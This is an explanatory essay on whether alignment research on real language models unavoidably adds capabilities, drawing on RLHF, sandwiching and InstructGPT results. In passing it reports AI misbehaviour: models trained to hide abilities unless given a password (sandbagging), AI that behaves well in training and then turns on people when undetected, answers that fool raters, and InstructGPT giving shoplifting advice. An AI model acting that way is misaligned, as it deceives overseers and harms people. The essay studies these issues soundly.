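# Can alignment research be done on real models without giving them new capabilities?

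## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend, while capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Some people in AI safety think alignment researchers should keep out of capabilities work. They argue that if AI may become dangerous before anyone knows how to align it, every step toward that point does some harm, whatever the motive. Others answer that work on an actual model nearly always makes that model better at something, and that this is the purpose of much alignment work. TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that some people accuse AI companies of doing capabilities work and calling it alignment, while others think the two are so closely tied that nobody can do good alignment research without capability gains.

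A researcher with a year and a modest computing budget wants to study alignment on a language model of the sort people use, without hastening dangerous AI. Whether she can do both depends a good deal on what "capability" means, and people use that word for several different things.

### How a language model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a large language model. In the first stage, pre-training, a neural network predicts an immense quantity of text piece by piece, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not consistently respond to a question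 by answering it.

Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people's ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of the answer, which works for mathematics and programming. Developers then add software around the model, such as a chat window, web search, filters, and tools that let it act on a computer.

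Much alignment work on real models, meaning trained models of the kind people use, is done during post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This is awkward for a researcher who wants to avoid adding capabilities, because she would be using the same tools at the same stage as people trying to improve them.

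A researcher could avoid real models by using a toy agent, a small program she trains from scratch to, say, collect coins in a maze. She can build in the flaw she wants to study, and nobody would pay for the result. But a maze agent has no knowledge of people, so it is poorly suited to studying how a system might mislead them. She could also do theory, proving things about idealised agents without training a model. Even theory is not necessarily harmless. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) recalls that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for this kind of theory, kept its work secret because it thought the work might advance AI capabilities.

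### Latent ability, elicited ability, usefulness

Suppose a real model gets a certain algebra problem right in 5 of 100 independent attempts.

The model's *elicited ability* is what it does when someone asks in the ordinary way, with one question and one answer. On this problem, that is a 5% success rate. Its *latent ability* is what it could do under some prompt, sampling or light training, whether or not it normally does it. The chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, so sampling alone raises the success rate to 40% with ten attempts and 99.4% with a hundred. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts pass@*k*. They treat pass@1 as ordinary performance, and pass@*k* for a large *k* as a rough measure of what the model could do. *Usefulness* is the value of the model to those who use or sell it. A customer who can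 check answers automatically can almost always get a right one by paying for a hundred attempts, but a customer who can't check them gets about five right answers mixed in with ninety-five wrong ones.

The five right answers might be luck. To check for this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read by hand the reasoning behind a base model's right answers to 25 school mathematics problems. These were the problems in a question set that the model solved at least once, but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of the 25, at least one attempt contained a correct line of reasoning.

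Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) draw nearly the same distinction in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using different terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs, and *possesses* it if it does so under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the skill. For translation, a reasonable prompt could ask for a professional translator's answer but could not include a French–English dictionary. Latent ability is broader than what a model "possesses" because it also includes what light training would unlock. They also trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. This greatly reduced elicited ability but left most of the latent ability intact. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, without the password, often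 recovered most of the hidden performance.

Reinforcement learning tends to do the reverse. In one training run by Yue and colleagues, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while success within 256 attempts fell. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner case, in which ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate on a standard mathematics test from 49.8% to 66.4% on one attempt, but only from 95.4% to 95.6% within 256 attempts.

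The arithmetic of the method explains a good part of this. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and training strengthens or weakens it in proportion to its "advantage":

(*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

With groups of eight, about a third of the groups contain a success on the problem that the model solves 5 times in 100. If exactly one attempt in a group succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.) This kind of training can therefore raise a success rate from 5 in 100 to 60 in 100, but the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

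To reach such problems, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each time adding a teacher model's worked solutions to about twenty problems and then doing more reinforcement learning. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, and 226 of 538 problems that had been out of reach became solvable. In one comparison, on a contest set of 30 problems, the teacher's help improved only latent ability. The model solved 10.0% of the problems on one attempt after either ordinary or teacher-assisted training, but within 256 attempts it solved 50.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% after teacher-assisted training. That difference is three problems, so it shows that the two measures can diverge but very little about how often they do.

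This evidence does not establish that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has. In the same results, ordinary reinforcement learning raised one model's 256-attempt score on another contest from 12.2% to 36.7% and cut a different model's score on the standard test from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average change over all models and tests was close to zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such training does improve reasoning, and that the improvement shows up when one grades the reasoning as well as the final answer.

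Part of the disagreement is about where to draw lines. Latent ability means little without a limit on attempts, since random typing would eventually solve the problem. Even with a limit, a model that fails every attempt may still have the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model with no success in 128 attempts may have a true success rate of up to about 3 in 128, and at that rate another 256 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. The same paper counts a task as feasible for a model only when the success rate exceeds zero by some margin. Training that raises the success rate on the algebra problem from 5 to 60 percent therefore creates a capability if the margin is one half, but not if it is one in a hundred, because the model had already cleared that margin. "Light training" is also imprecise, since sixty worked solutions may teach a model something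 new or unlock something it could already do, and the scores alone do not show which.

A model can become more useful with hardly any change in what it can do, and ChatGPT is the standard example. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman of OpenAI says that its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors, but that it was more accessible and usable. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z much the same: the models OpenAI sold to programmers and the one behind ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology", with a small difference from RLHF. Neither is a neutral witness, since both had a product to explain, but the distinction they make is real. If the 5-in-100 model is made polite and cheap and given a pleasant chat window, more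 people will use it, but it will still get the algebra wrong 95 times in 100.

### New for this model, or new for the leading models

A leading model may already solve the algebra problem 98 times in 100. If the researcher raises a small, freely available model's score from 5 to 60, she has added an ability to that model but not to the world's best one. The clearest case is distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already has the skill. But it can spread advanced abilities quickly, in some cases with as few as 1,000 examples. That spread matters to someone worried about misuse, but much less to someone worried about how soon the first dangerously capable system arrives.

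Researchers publish methods as well as models. A training technique that a researcher tests on a small model may also work on a leading one, in which case the small model's score is a poor measure of the technique's full effect.

### Is alignment research just a part of capabilities research?

If "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI more desirable to a company, alignment research counts as capabilities research by definition, since companies want systems that do what they intend. The usual reply is that alignment is then a very small subset of capabilities. Faster chips, the software libraries that run neural networks on them, better optimisation algorithms and the transformer architecture have all made AI more capable, but none of them determines what an AI system will try to do.

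That reply is correct but gives the researcher almost no help. From it she learns what share of capabilities research is alignment, but she needs to know what share of alignment projects add capability. Under this definition, every alignment project whose result a company would want adds capability, so the definition cannot help her choose among them.

An equally loose definition of alignment could count capability gains as alignment gains. The programmers of a chess program intend it to win, so every gain in playing strength could be called a gain in alignment. The word "try" prevents this, because a program that tries to win but loses is still aligned, even though it is weak.

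Even under tighter definitions, there is a large overlap between alignment and capabilities research. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a web essay written partly to interest capabilities researchers in alignment, defines capabilities work as enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems, and lists more than a dozen topics that belong to both fields, including factuality and interpretability. Ngo concludes that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research. He argues that good research connects distant subjects in ways nobody foresees (studying the stars, for example, produced the laws of motion for objects on Earth), and that researchers who disagree about the danger also disagree about which effects are good. He adds that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance on a narrow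 task and does not generalise far.

### Differential progress

Differential progress is the aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities. One reply to *Defining alignment research* compares this to assembling a dangerous machine, where it seems best to add the parts that make it dangerous last, though the reply concedes that there may now be too little time for this. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds a reason that becomes stronger as AI advances. If AI systems come to do most capabilities research, very fast, while safety research still depends on slow human work, developers must either sharply restrain capabilities or hope that the safety problem turns out to be easy.

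The aim is to widen the margin between when the needed alignment methods are ready and when dangerous systems arrive, so it allows some capability gains. A project that brings the methods forward by a month and dangerous systems forward by a day widens the margin by about 29 days. Such figures are guesses, which makes the idea easy to misuse, and critics say people have used it to excuse ordinary capabilities work.

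One can also argue that capability progress itself helps alignment. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* points out that Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, studies language models that would not exist without the deep learning revolution. This example shows that some capability progress helped, but not that more would, since alignment researchers already have more capable models than they have managed to understand. A compromise would speed up only the abilities that alignment research needs. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* is sceptical because AI systems must be both skilled and trustworthy before people can hand them conceptual alignment research. Of the two, skill is more likely to come from general progress, without being targeted.

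### Three judgements about a project

A researcher first has to judge whether her project adds capabilities, in what sense, and to which models. A capability gain that is a side effect of safety research is called a capability externality.

Then she has to judge how much harm the gain does. TW123 would drop the labels and ask whether the work has a chance of reducing the risk from AI, counting any harmful change in timelines against it, and whether markets, governments and social status already reward it enough. If those rewards would have led a company to do the same work next quarter, her capability gain does little harm and her alignment gain does little good.

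The remaining judgement is about transfer, meaning whether a result from one kind of system holds for a more capable kind, and eventually for superhuman systems, whose work people cannot reliably judge. One commenter in *Alignment and capabilities* reserves the word "alignment" for methods that keep working after AI has become much more capable than people and their organisations. By that standard, even a large success on the algebra problem proves little, because the training worked only because someone could check the answers. Rewarding right answers may raise a model from 5 correct answers in 100 to 60 without giving any guidance on problems where nobody can recognise a right answer.

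## The argument that alignment work on a real model must make it more capable

People who expect alignment work on a real model to add capability usually reason in something like four steps.

1. To test an alignment method, a researcher needs a model that shows the failing she wants to fix.
2. Such a failing is often a gap between what the model could do for people and what it does.
3. A method that works closes the gap, and the model then does something for people that it did not do before.
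4. A model that does more for people is more capable.

Suppose a model's training data included the correct dose of a common painkiller many times, but the model gives a parent a wrong figure from a web forum. A researcher can use this model to test a method for making models truthful. If the method works, the model gives the parent the right dose, and it has become better at something people will pay for. The researcher would have had nothing to fix if the model had already given the right dose, and making the model truthful would not have helped if it had never learned the dose.

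Some people argue that researchers should wait because they need a visible failing to study. In *Frequent arguments about alignment*, a dialogue by a co-founder of OpenAI, a sceptic says that work on superhuman models will stay speculative until such models exist. The advocate, whose side the author mostly takes, agrees that research goes faster once people can observe the problem, but thinks existing models already leave plenty to do. Others argue that the same need is a reason to advance capabilities. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* gives the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. It gave confident nonsense in answer to questions outside its knowledge, which gave researchers a crude form of deception to study. A commenter there asked, using made-up numbers, whether it is better to have ten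 years to solve alignment, with only the last two spent on the kind of AI that matters, or six years spent entirely on that kind. Another commenter thought the argument for more capability might have been stronger earlier, since researchers can already do a lot with the language models they have.

### Cotra's case for closing the gap on purpose

Ajeya Cotra made a detailed case for such work in 2021, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Her example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It had been trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, and its answers to certain prompts suggested that it could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But when someone just asked it a question, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge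 than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had it.

She called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning only that they are, or could become, better at some task than some particular group of people, such as crowd workers hired online. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write a simple scoring rule. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any person, didn't suit her purposes because the rules of Go determine who has won, and that signal is enough to train the program to its full strength.

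Cotra gave four rough criteria for the projects she had in mind:

- The researcher should fine-tune an existing large model, preferably one with well over a billion weights, because larger models are more likely to know things they don't use.
- She should not make the model larger. Training GPT-4 would not have counted, since Cotra wanted to draw out what models could already do.
- People should supply the training signal, probably including ratings of the model's output. If a formula or a ready-made dataset can do the job, the task is probably not fuzzy enough. Cotra thought self-driving cars mostly failed on this count, because simple measures such as the distance to other cars would probably suffice.
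- The model should become genuinely useful, at something like giving advice, writing code or translating. It need not be a product, but one should be able to imagine turning it into one.

Cotra asked for useful results, which made one kind of capability gain part of success. She treated usefulness as a sign that the researcher had picked a hard enough problem. If nobody would value the result, she suspected that aligning the model had been too easy to teach anyone much.

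### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way for people to check that they have got the best out of a model that knows more than they do. The researcher picks a task at which the model is more able than one group of people but less able than another, then tries to help the less able group train the model as well as the more able group can.

A researcher could, for example, use short programming puzzles. Experienced engineers write sample solutions and rate the model's attempts, and she fine-tunes a copy of the model on these solutions and ratings. People who cannot program then train another copy, with help. An AI assistant might explain in plain words what a piece of code does. The researcher might split a hard judgement into small questions for several people, or train her workers and learn whose answers to trust. But these tools must not contain the engineers' expertise, or success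 would be little evidence that the method works in subjects that have no experts. Finally, she compares the two copies on new puzzles.

Suppose the copy trained by engineers solves 80 puzzles in 100, a copy trained by non-programmers without help solves 50, and a copy trained by non-programmers with help solves 65. The help has added 15 puzzles, which closes half of the 30-puzzle gap. Because all three copies start from the same model, the differences between them come from the supervision.

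Even if the experiment succeeded completely, the non-programmers' copy would only match the one the engineers had already trained, so the experiment need not produce a model that programs better than before. The method is new, and it is meant to work later, when a model is better than the experts too. For that stage, Cotra suggested giving experts and non-experts the same help. If hedge-fund analysts and ordinary people with that help trained stock-picking models that behaved alike, the quality of the supervision would no longer depend on who supplied it.

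### How the work might reduce risk, and two objections

Cotra's general reason was that people will eventually have to supervise systems that know more than they do about nearly everything, and she thought they should start by practicing on systems that know more than some people about one thing. Any serious problems would then probably appear first in models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Cotra expected this practice to reduce risk in three ways. First, it would build up know-how that theory does not supply, such as how to choose and train human judges, how to word their questions and how to combine their answers. Second, it would give people better assistants for forecasting, policy and research by the time much more powerful AI arrived. Without the practice, those who use AI to pursue easily measured goals, such as clicks or money, would have an advantage over those whose goals are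 hard to measure. Third, it might uncover a lasting solution to alignment, or confirm one that theorists had proposed. Cotra guessed that this third benefit accounted for between a third and three quarters of the value. She conceded that it was the part most exposed to the worry that an AI might behave well in training and then turn on people once it could get away with it.

Cotra acknowledged that this work overlaps with product development, but said the two differ in several ways. Companies often improve their results by training a bigger model, which her criteria rule out. They choose easy tasks and hire the best people to supervise them, whereas sandwiching deliberately does without those people. Companies also accept tricks that work for one product, while she wanted methods that would work across subjects and on models a hundred times larger.

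Part of this reply is out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, so leaving a model's size unchanged no longer distinguishes alignment projects from commercial ones. Working without experts still distinguishes them, since a company selling a coding product has no reason to let non-programmers train the model when it can hire engineers. General methods may make the capability gain larger. One early reader of Cotra's proposal observed that a tool for getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would probably get good advice out of it on other subjects too.

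Alignment researchers could instead aim only to stop models from doing bad things, such as lying or using racist slurs. Cotra wanted more of that work too, but she did not think it deserved priority, because most of it does not teach anyone how to supervise a model on tasks that people find hard to judge. She also did not think it was more neglected. A company can avoid hard-to-judge tasks by choosing a product for which experts are easy to find, but it can't easily sell a product that keeps misbehaving. Her argument is about which work teaches more, so a researcher whose main concern is to avoid capability gains could accept all of it and still choose to work on bad behaviour.

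### Christiano's reasons for building the simple version first

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions and because an AI might turn against them too quickly for anyone to correct it. He still thought someone should build the simple version first.

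His main reason was that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. It is hard to interest people in a flaw of RLHF before anyone has built RLHF and observed the flaw. Building it also tests predictions about where it will fail. He thought much of the earlier alignment research was needed only if learning from people took an impractical number of ratings, and that trying it would show whether it did.

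Christiano also thought that the more ambitious proposals needed the same parts. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them evaluate other AI systems. Both involve learning what to reward from a judge whose time is expensive, which is also the core of RLHF. He worried that an alignment community that avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful might do no engineering at all, and so be unable to carry out its own plans.

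Before counting an improvement to RLHF as worth making, he asked for a reason to think it addresses an important failure, such as a model that "knows" something it isn't telling people.

Christiano himself gave a good argument, in hindsight, against the early work. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. He had expected methods like debate to give interesting results on a mid-sized model of the time, and he estimated that he was off by a factor of about a hundred. People could therefore have waited for others to build RLHF and worked in the meantime on something that succeeds at small scale. This argument weakens the claim about timing more than the claim that later methods need the same parts.

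*What just happened?*, a critical history of the period by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, is harsher. It calls the RLHF papers impressive engineering, but says a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done very little in them differently. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, because later alignment work and a product may need the same method. But it means an outsider cannot tell from the papers which purpose they served.

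### Looking inside the model instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal and was more positive than she had expected, but he would have started elsewhere. GPT-3 contains medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the model it was or how to make the model apply it. Yudkowsky wanted people to find that knowledge and put it to use. He had less hope for methods that look for better ways to influence the model without examining its internals.

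He considered sandwiching a different and in some ways much more ambitious project, because it tries to make a system perform better than its training data. He thought this amounted to asking for a capability and hoping that whatever delivers it will also be easier to align. But he did see a real alignment problem in it, because a system that searches for answers people like may find answers that fool them. Sandwiching can check for this, since the more able group can see whether the less able group has been fooled.

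Yudkowsky also worried that people would conclude too much from a success. The method might have worked only because the AI was too weak to model human psychology in detail, because it was not searching very hard, or because the test resembled the training. He wanted researchers to list such conditions openly.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI at the time, shared the preference for looking inside models. His main worry was that Cotra's plan would waste effort, because making GPT-3 give good medical advice takes a lot of medical work that has little to do with alignment. He would rather have had people try to make it give truthful answers. He compared this to Go, where researchers learn a lot about AI from a general approach but very little from one full of Go-specific tricks. Cotra replied that researchers should skip the product engineering. She also feared that people asked to work on honesty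 would correct errors anyone can spot, when the interesting cases are those where the model has better information than its supervisors. Hubinger found this partly convincing, and both approved of an OpenAI project, led by Christiano, that had trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The project made the model try to be helpful without turning it into a finished product.

Looking inside the model may not avoid capability gains either. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thinks that most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably also helps them make it more capable. He expects that anyone who understood in detail how a language model works would find a tangle of accidents and makeshift solutions. He thinks people would have to sort out this tangle before they could aim the system reliably, but that doing so would also help the system notice opportunities sooner and make fewer mistakes.

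Soares also guesses that the capability gains would come first, because it is easier to see what is hindering a system's performance than how to redirect the system. Alignment would then always lag behind capabilities. He therefore wants people to stop and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds, rather than pause to give alignment researchers more time. His fallback is to make AI a science again, with theories that predict how an artificial mind will behave, as long as something prevents that science from causing a catastrophe before it is mature.

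Soares presents this as a prediction. He supports it with comparisons to old software, bureaucracies and the oddities of biology, all of which look worse the more closely one examines them. The comparisons make it plausible that a model's insides are a mess, but they are much weaker evidence that the first people to understand the mess will use that understanding to build stronger systems.

### Where "more capable" changes its meaning

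Cotra and Soares both expect alignment work to make models more capable, but in different ways. Cotra's researcher gets GPT-3 to give advice it was already able to give, which raises its elicited ability and its usefulness. Soares expects people to build systems that reach better conclusions than the old ones could reach under any prompt, which is a gain in latent ability.

The four steps support only the first kind of gain, because they assume that the model already has an ability it isn't fully using. People who object to capability research mostly fear the arrival of systems that can do dangerous things. Drawing out an existing ability does not by itself bring such systems closer, so the fact that a model now gives better advice is not enough to show that dangerous AI will come sooner.

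Training may teach a model new abilities while drawing out those it already has, and Cotra's rule against larger models does not prevent this. Cai and colleagues, for example, raised latent ability with further training alone. A more useful model may also attract funding for a stronger one.

The method itself may matter more than either. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that the weaknesses that hold AI back in alignment research also hold it back elsewhere, and lists among them poor reasoning in domains without ground truth, where answers can't be independently checked. If sandwiching produced a reliable way for people to reward good work on fuzzy tasks, developers could extend the reinforcement learning that works for mathematics and programming to many of the tasks that software cannot check. This would be a much larger gain than better health advice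 from one model, and it would result from the success that Cotra hoped for.

*Frequent arguments about alignment* accepts that nobody can fully separate advances in alignment from advances in capability, but describes them as different directions to push in. Alignment methods make it easier to train a model towards goals that are hard to measure, such as being helpful or truthful. Greater capability sometimes helps with those goals too, but it also makes a model more harmful if someone misuses it. For example, a powerful model trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can do far more damage than a weak one.

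Some people welcome the overlap between alignment and capability work. The alignment tax is what developers lose in performance, effort or time by making a model aligned, and it is negative if alignment improves performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a method which steers models away from dangerous behaviour and also makes them more capable is probably preferable to one that doesn't affect capability, because the pull towards more capable AI is already so strong. It also warns against passing off capability gains as safety work. The preference makes sense if developers would refuse a method that didn't make their models more capable, but if they would adopt it anyway, the extra capability doesn't improve safety.

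### Why "must" is wrong and "most" is unsettled

The step about gaps is often true but not always, so the conclusion doesn't hold in every case. Some projects study a visible failing in a real model without making that model more capable. For example, a researcher can measure how often a model gives worse health advice than it could, and publish the figure without changing the weights. She can also train a model to forget how to make a poison, which leaves it able to do less than before.

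A researcher can also create a gap between what a model can do and what it shows. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A method that recovers those abilities roughly restores the original model, so a researcher can test the method without giving any model an ability that the original lacked. What she learns may still help other people get more out of models that were never locked.

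Whether *most* alignment research adds capability is an empirical question. Answering it would require sampling projects, settling on one meaning of "capability", and comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Neither Soares nor those who think the overlap is small did any of this. The answer could also change from year to year, since the share of projects that add capability would probably be higher when most alignment researchers were fine-tuning models on human ratings than when most were designing tests.

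Comparing the work with what would have happened without it creates a problem for its defenders. One commenter on *Frequent arguments about alignment* claimed that even the parts of alignment research that look like plain capabilities work were not happening by default, and that people motivated by alignment had done the vast majority of it on large models. If so, the work was neglected, which is a reason to do it, but those people were also responsible for whatever capability it added. According to a reply to that comment, the disagreement depends on whether progress on learning from human feedback unlocks more alignment work than capabilities work. Its author leaned towards thinking that it unlocks more alignment work, but thought that reasonable people could differ.

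### Ngo's alternative to sorting research by its effects

Richard Ngo would rather not classify research by its effects, and he lists methods that can advance both alignment and capabilities. RLHF makes models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Scalable oversight can catch misbehaviour and improve training data. In one project, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to inspect its reasoning or steer it towards better performance. Methods for extracting a model's unstated knowledge might one day recover what AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, has learned about how proteins fold. Anyone classifying these methods by their effects would have to weigh the two uses of each against each other, often before either had appeared.

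People also weigh a project's pros and cons badly when they want it to go ahead. *What just happened?* points out that the future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which her work helps. One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. As the author remembers it, the team lead argued that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and this was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The project also comes close to meeting all of Cotra's criteria, since the team fine-tuned an existing large model with human feedback and made it more useful without making it larger.

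Ngo proposes two other questions about a project. The first is whether it aims to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be rare and may appear only when the model predicts it will go undetected. He compares preventing the worst behaviour to computer security, which takes different skills from ordinary programming and is often neglected unless some team makes it a priority. The second is how far the project tries to understand what goes on inside a model. He compares this to psychology, where mid-twentieth-century behaviourists studied only what animals and people did, and later researchers found they could not explain language or complex animal behaviour without considering the mind. Ngo uses the two questions to form a grid, which he fills with examples.

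| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (training larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs that someone designed to cause failure) |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight | AI control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it) |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal computations) | Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised agents) |

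Ngo classes work near the top left of the grid as capabilities research and work near the bottom right as alignment research, though he grants that the exact placement is subjective. Sandwiching, as a form of scalable oversight, belongs in the middle square.

A researcher can place her project on the grid before she has any results, which she could not do if she sorted projects by their effects. But the grid does not predict whether a project will advance capabilities. The bottom right square holds agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI kept secret for fear of advancing capabilities. The bottom row is about understanding cognition, which Soares expects to yield stronger systems before aligned ones. A researcher who switches from RLHF to mechanistic interpretability moves towards alignment research as Ngo defines it, but she still does not know whether her results will make models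 more capable.

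## What training on human feedback did to capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of how RLHF changed their models' abilities. Scores rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on model size, the test, and how the testers posed the question.

### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They did it in three steps:

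1. People wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each prompt, and people ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number called the reward. The number should be higher for answers that people like better.
3. The fine-tuned model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

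The reward model saved a lot of human work, because nobody had to read the roughly 256,000 answers that the model being trained wrote in the third step.

OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model predicts the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

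Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice.

Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a painkiller. Answer A gives the correct dose and answer B gives a figure from a web forum. If the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the labeller prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the reward model more. With many labellers, the difference settles at 1 if 73% prefer A. The formula doesn't include the correct dose, so if most labellers trust the forum's figure, the reward model will learn to favour it.

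Reinforcement learning may also find strange answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that they started with:

total = reward − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training has made answer A about 22,000 times as likely as before, the logarithm of that ratio is 10 and the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the total for that answer falls from 1.2 to 1.0. This mild penalty leaves the model a lot of room to change.

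### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers to prompts, most of which came from its customers. It used this data to train models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. The contractors then compared the models' answers on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, even when GPT-3 got a few-shot prompt, which begins with worked examples. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 got the examples. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

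The small model won despite having much less latent ability than the large GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, it scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. Training on human feedback had increased its usefulness and its elicited ability on customers' requests. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt narrowed the large InstructGPT's lead from 85% to 71%, so a better prompt could also provide at least part of what RLHF added.

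The gain extended to harmful requests. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 continued with a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice. OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it follows harmful instructions. Someone worried about misuse would count this as a capability gain, although GPT-3's training data probably contained the same advice.

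On several standard tests, RLHF made the model worse. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-weight models, with higher scores being better.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | No examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | With examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | No examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
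| | With examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | No examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | With examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | No examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | With examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data during reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the losses without making labellers like the answers less. On the smallest model, the researchers also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point. Even at a hundred times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it considerably lowered the reward model's scores for the answers.

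On DROP, the final model lost 12 points, almost half its score, when it got the question without examples, but only 2 points when it got examples first. The model therefore kept most of its latent ability even though its elicited ability fell. Most of the 12-point drop happened in the first step, when the model learned from people's written answers. The scoring may be one reason, because it counts how many words an answer shares with the expected one. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct answer.

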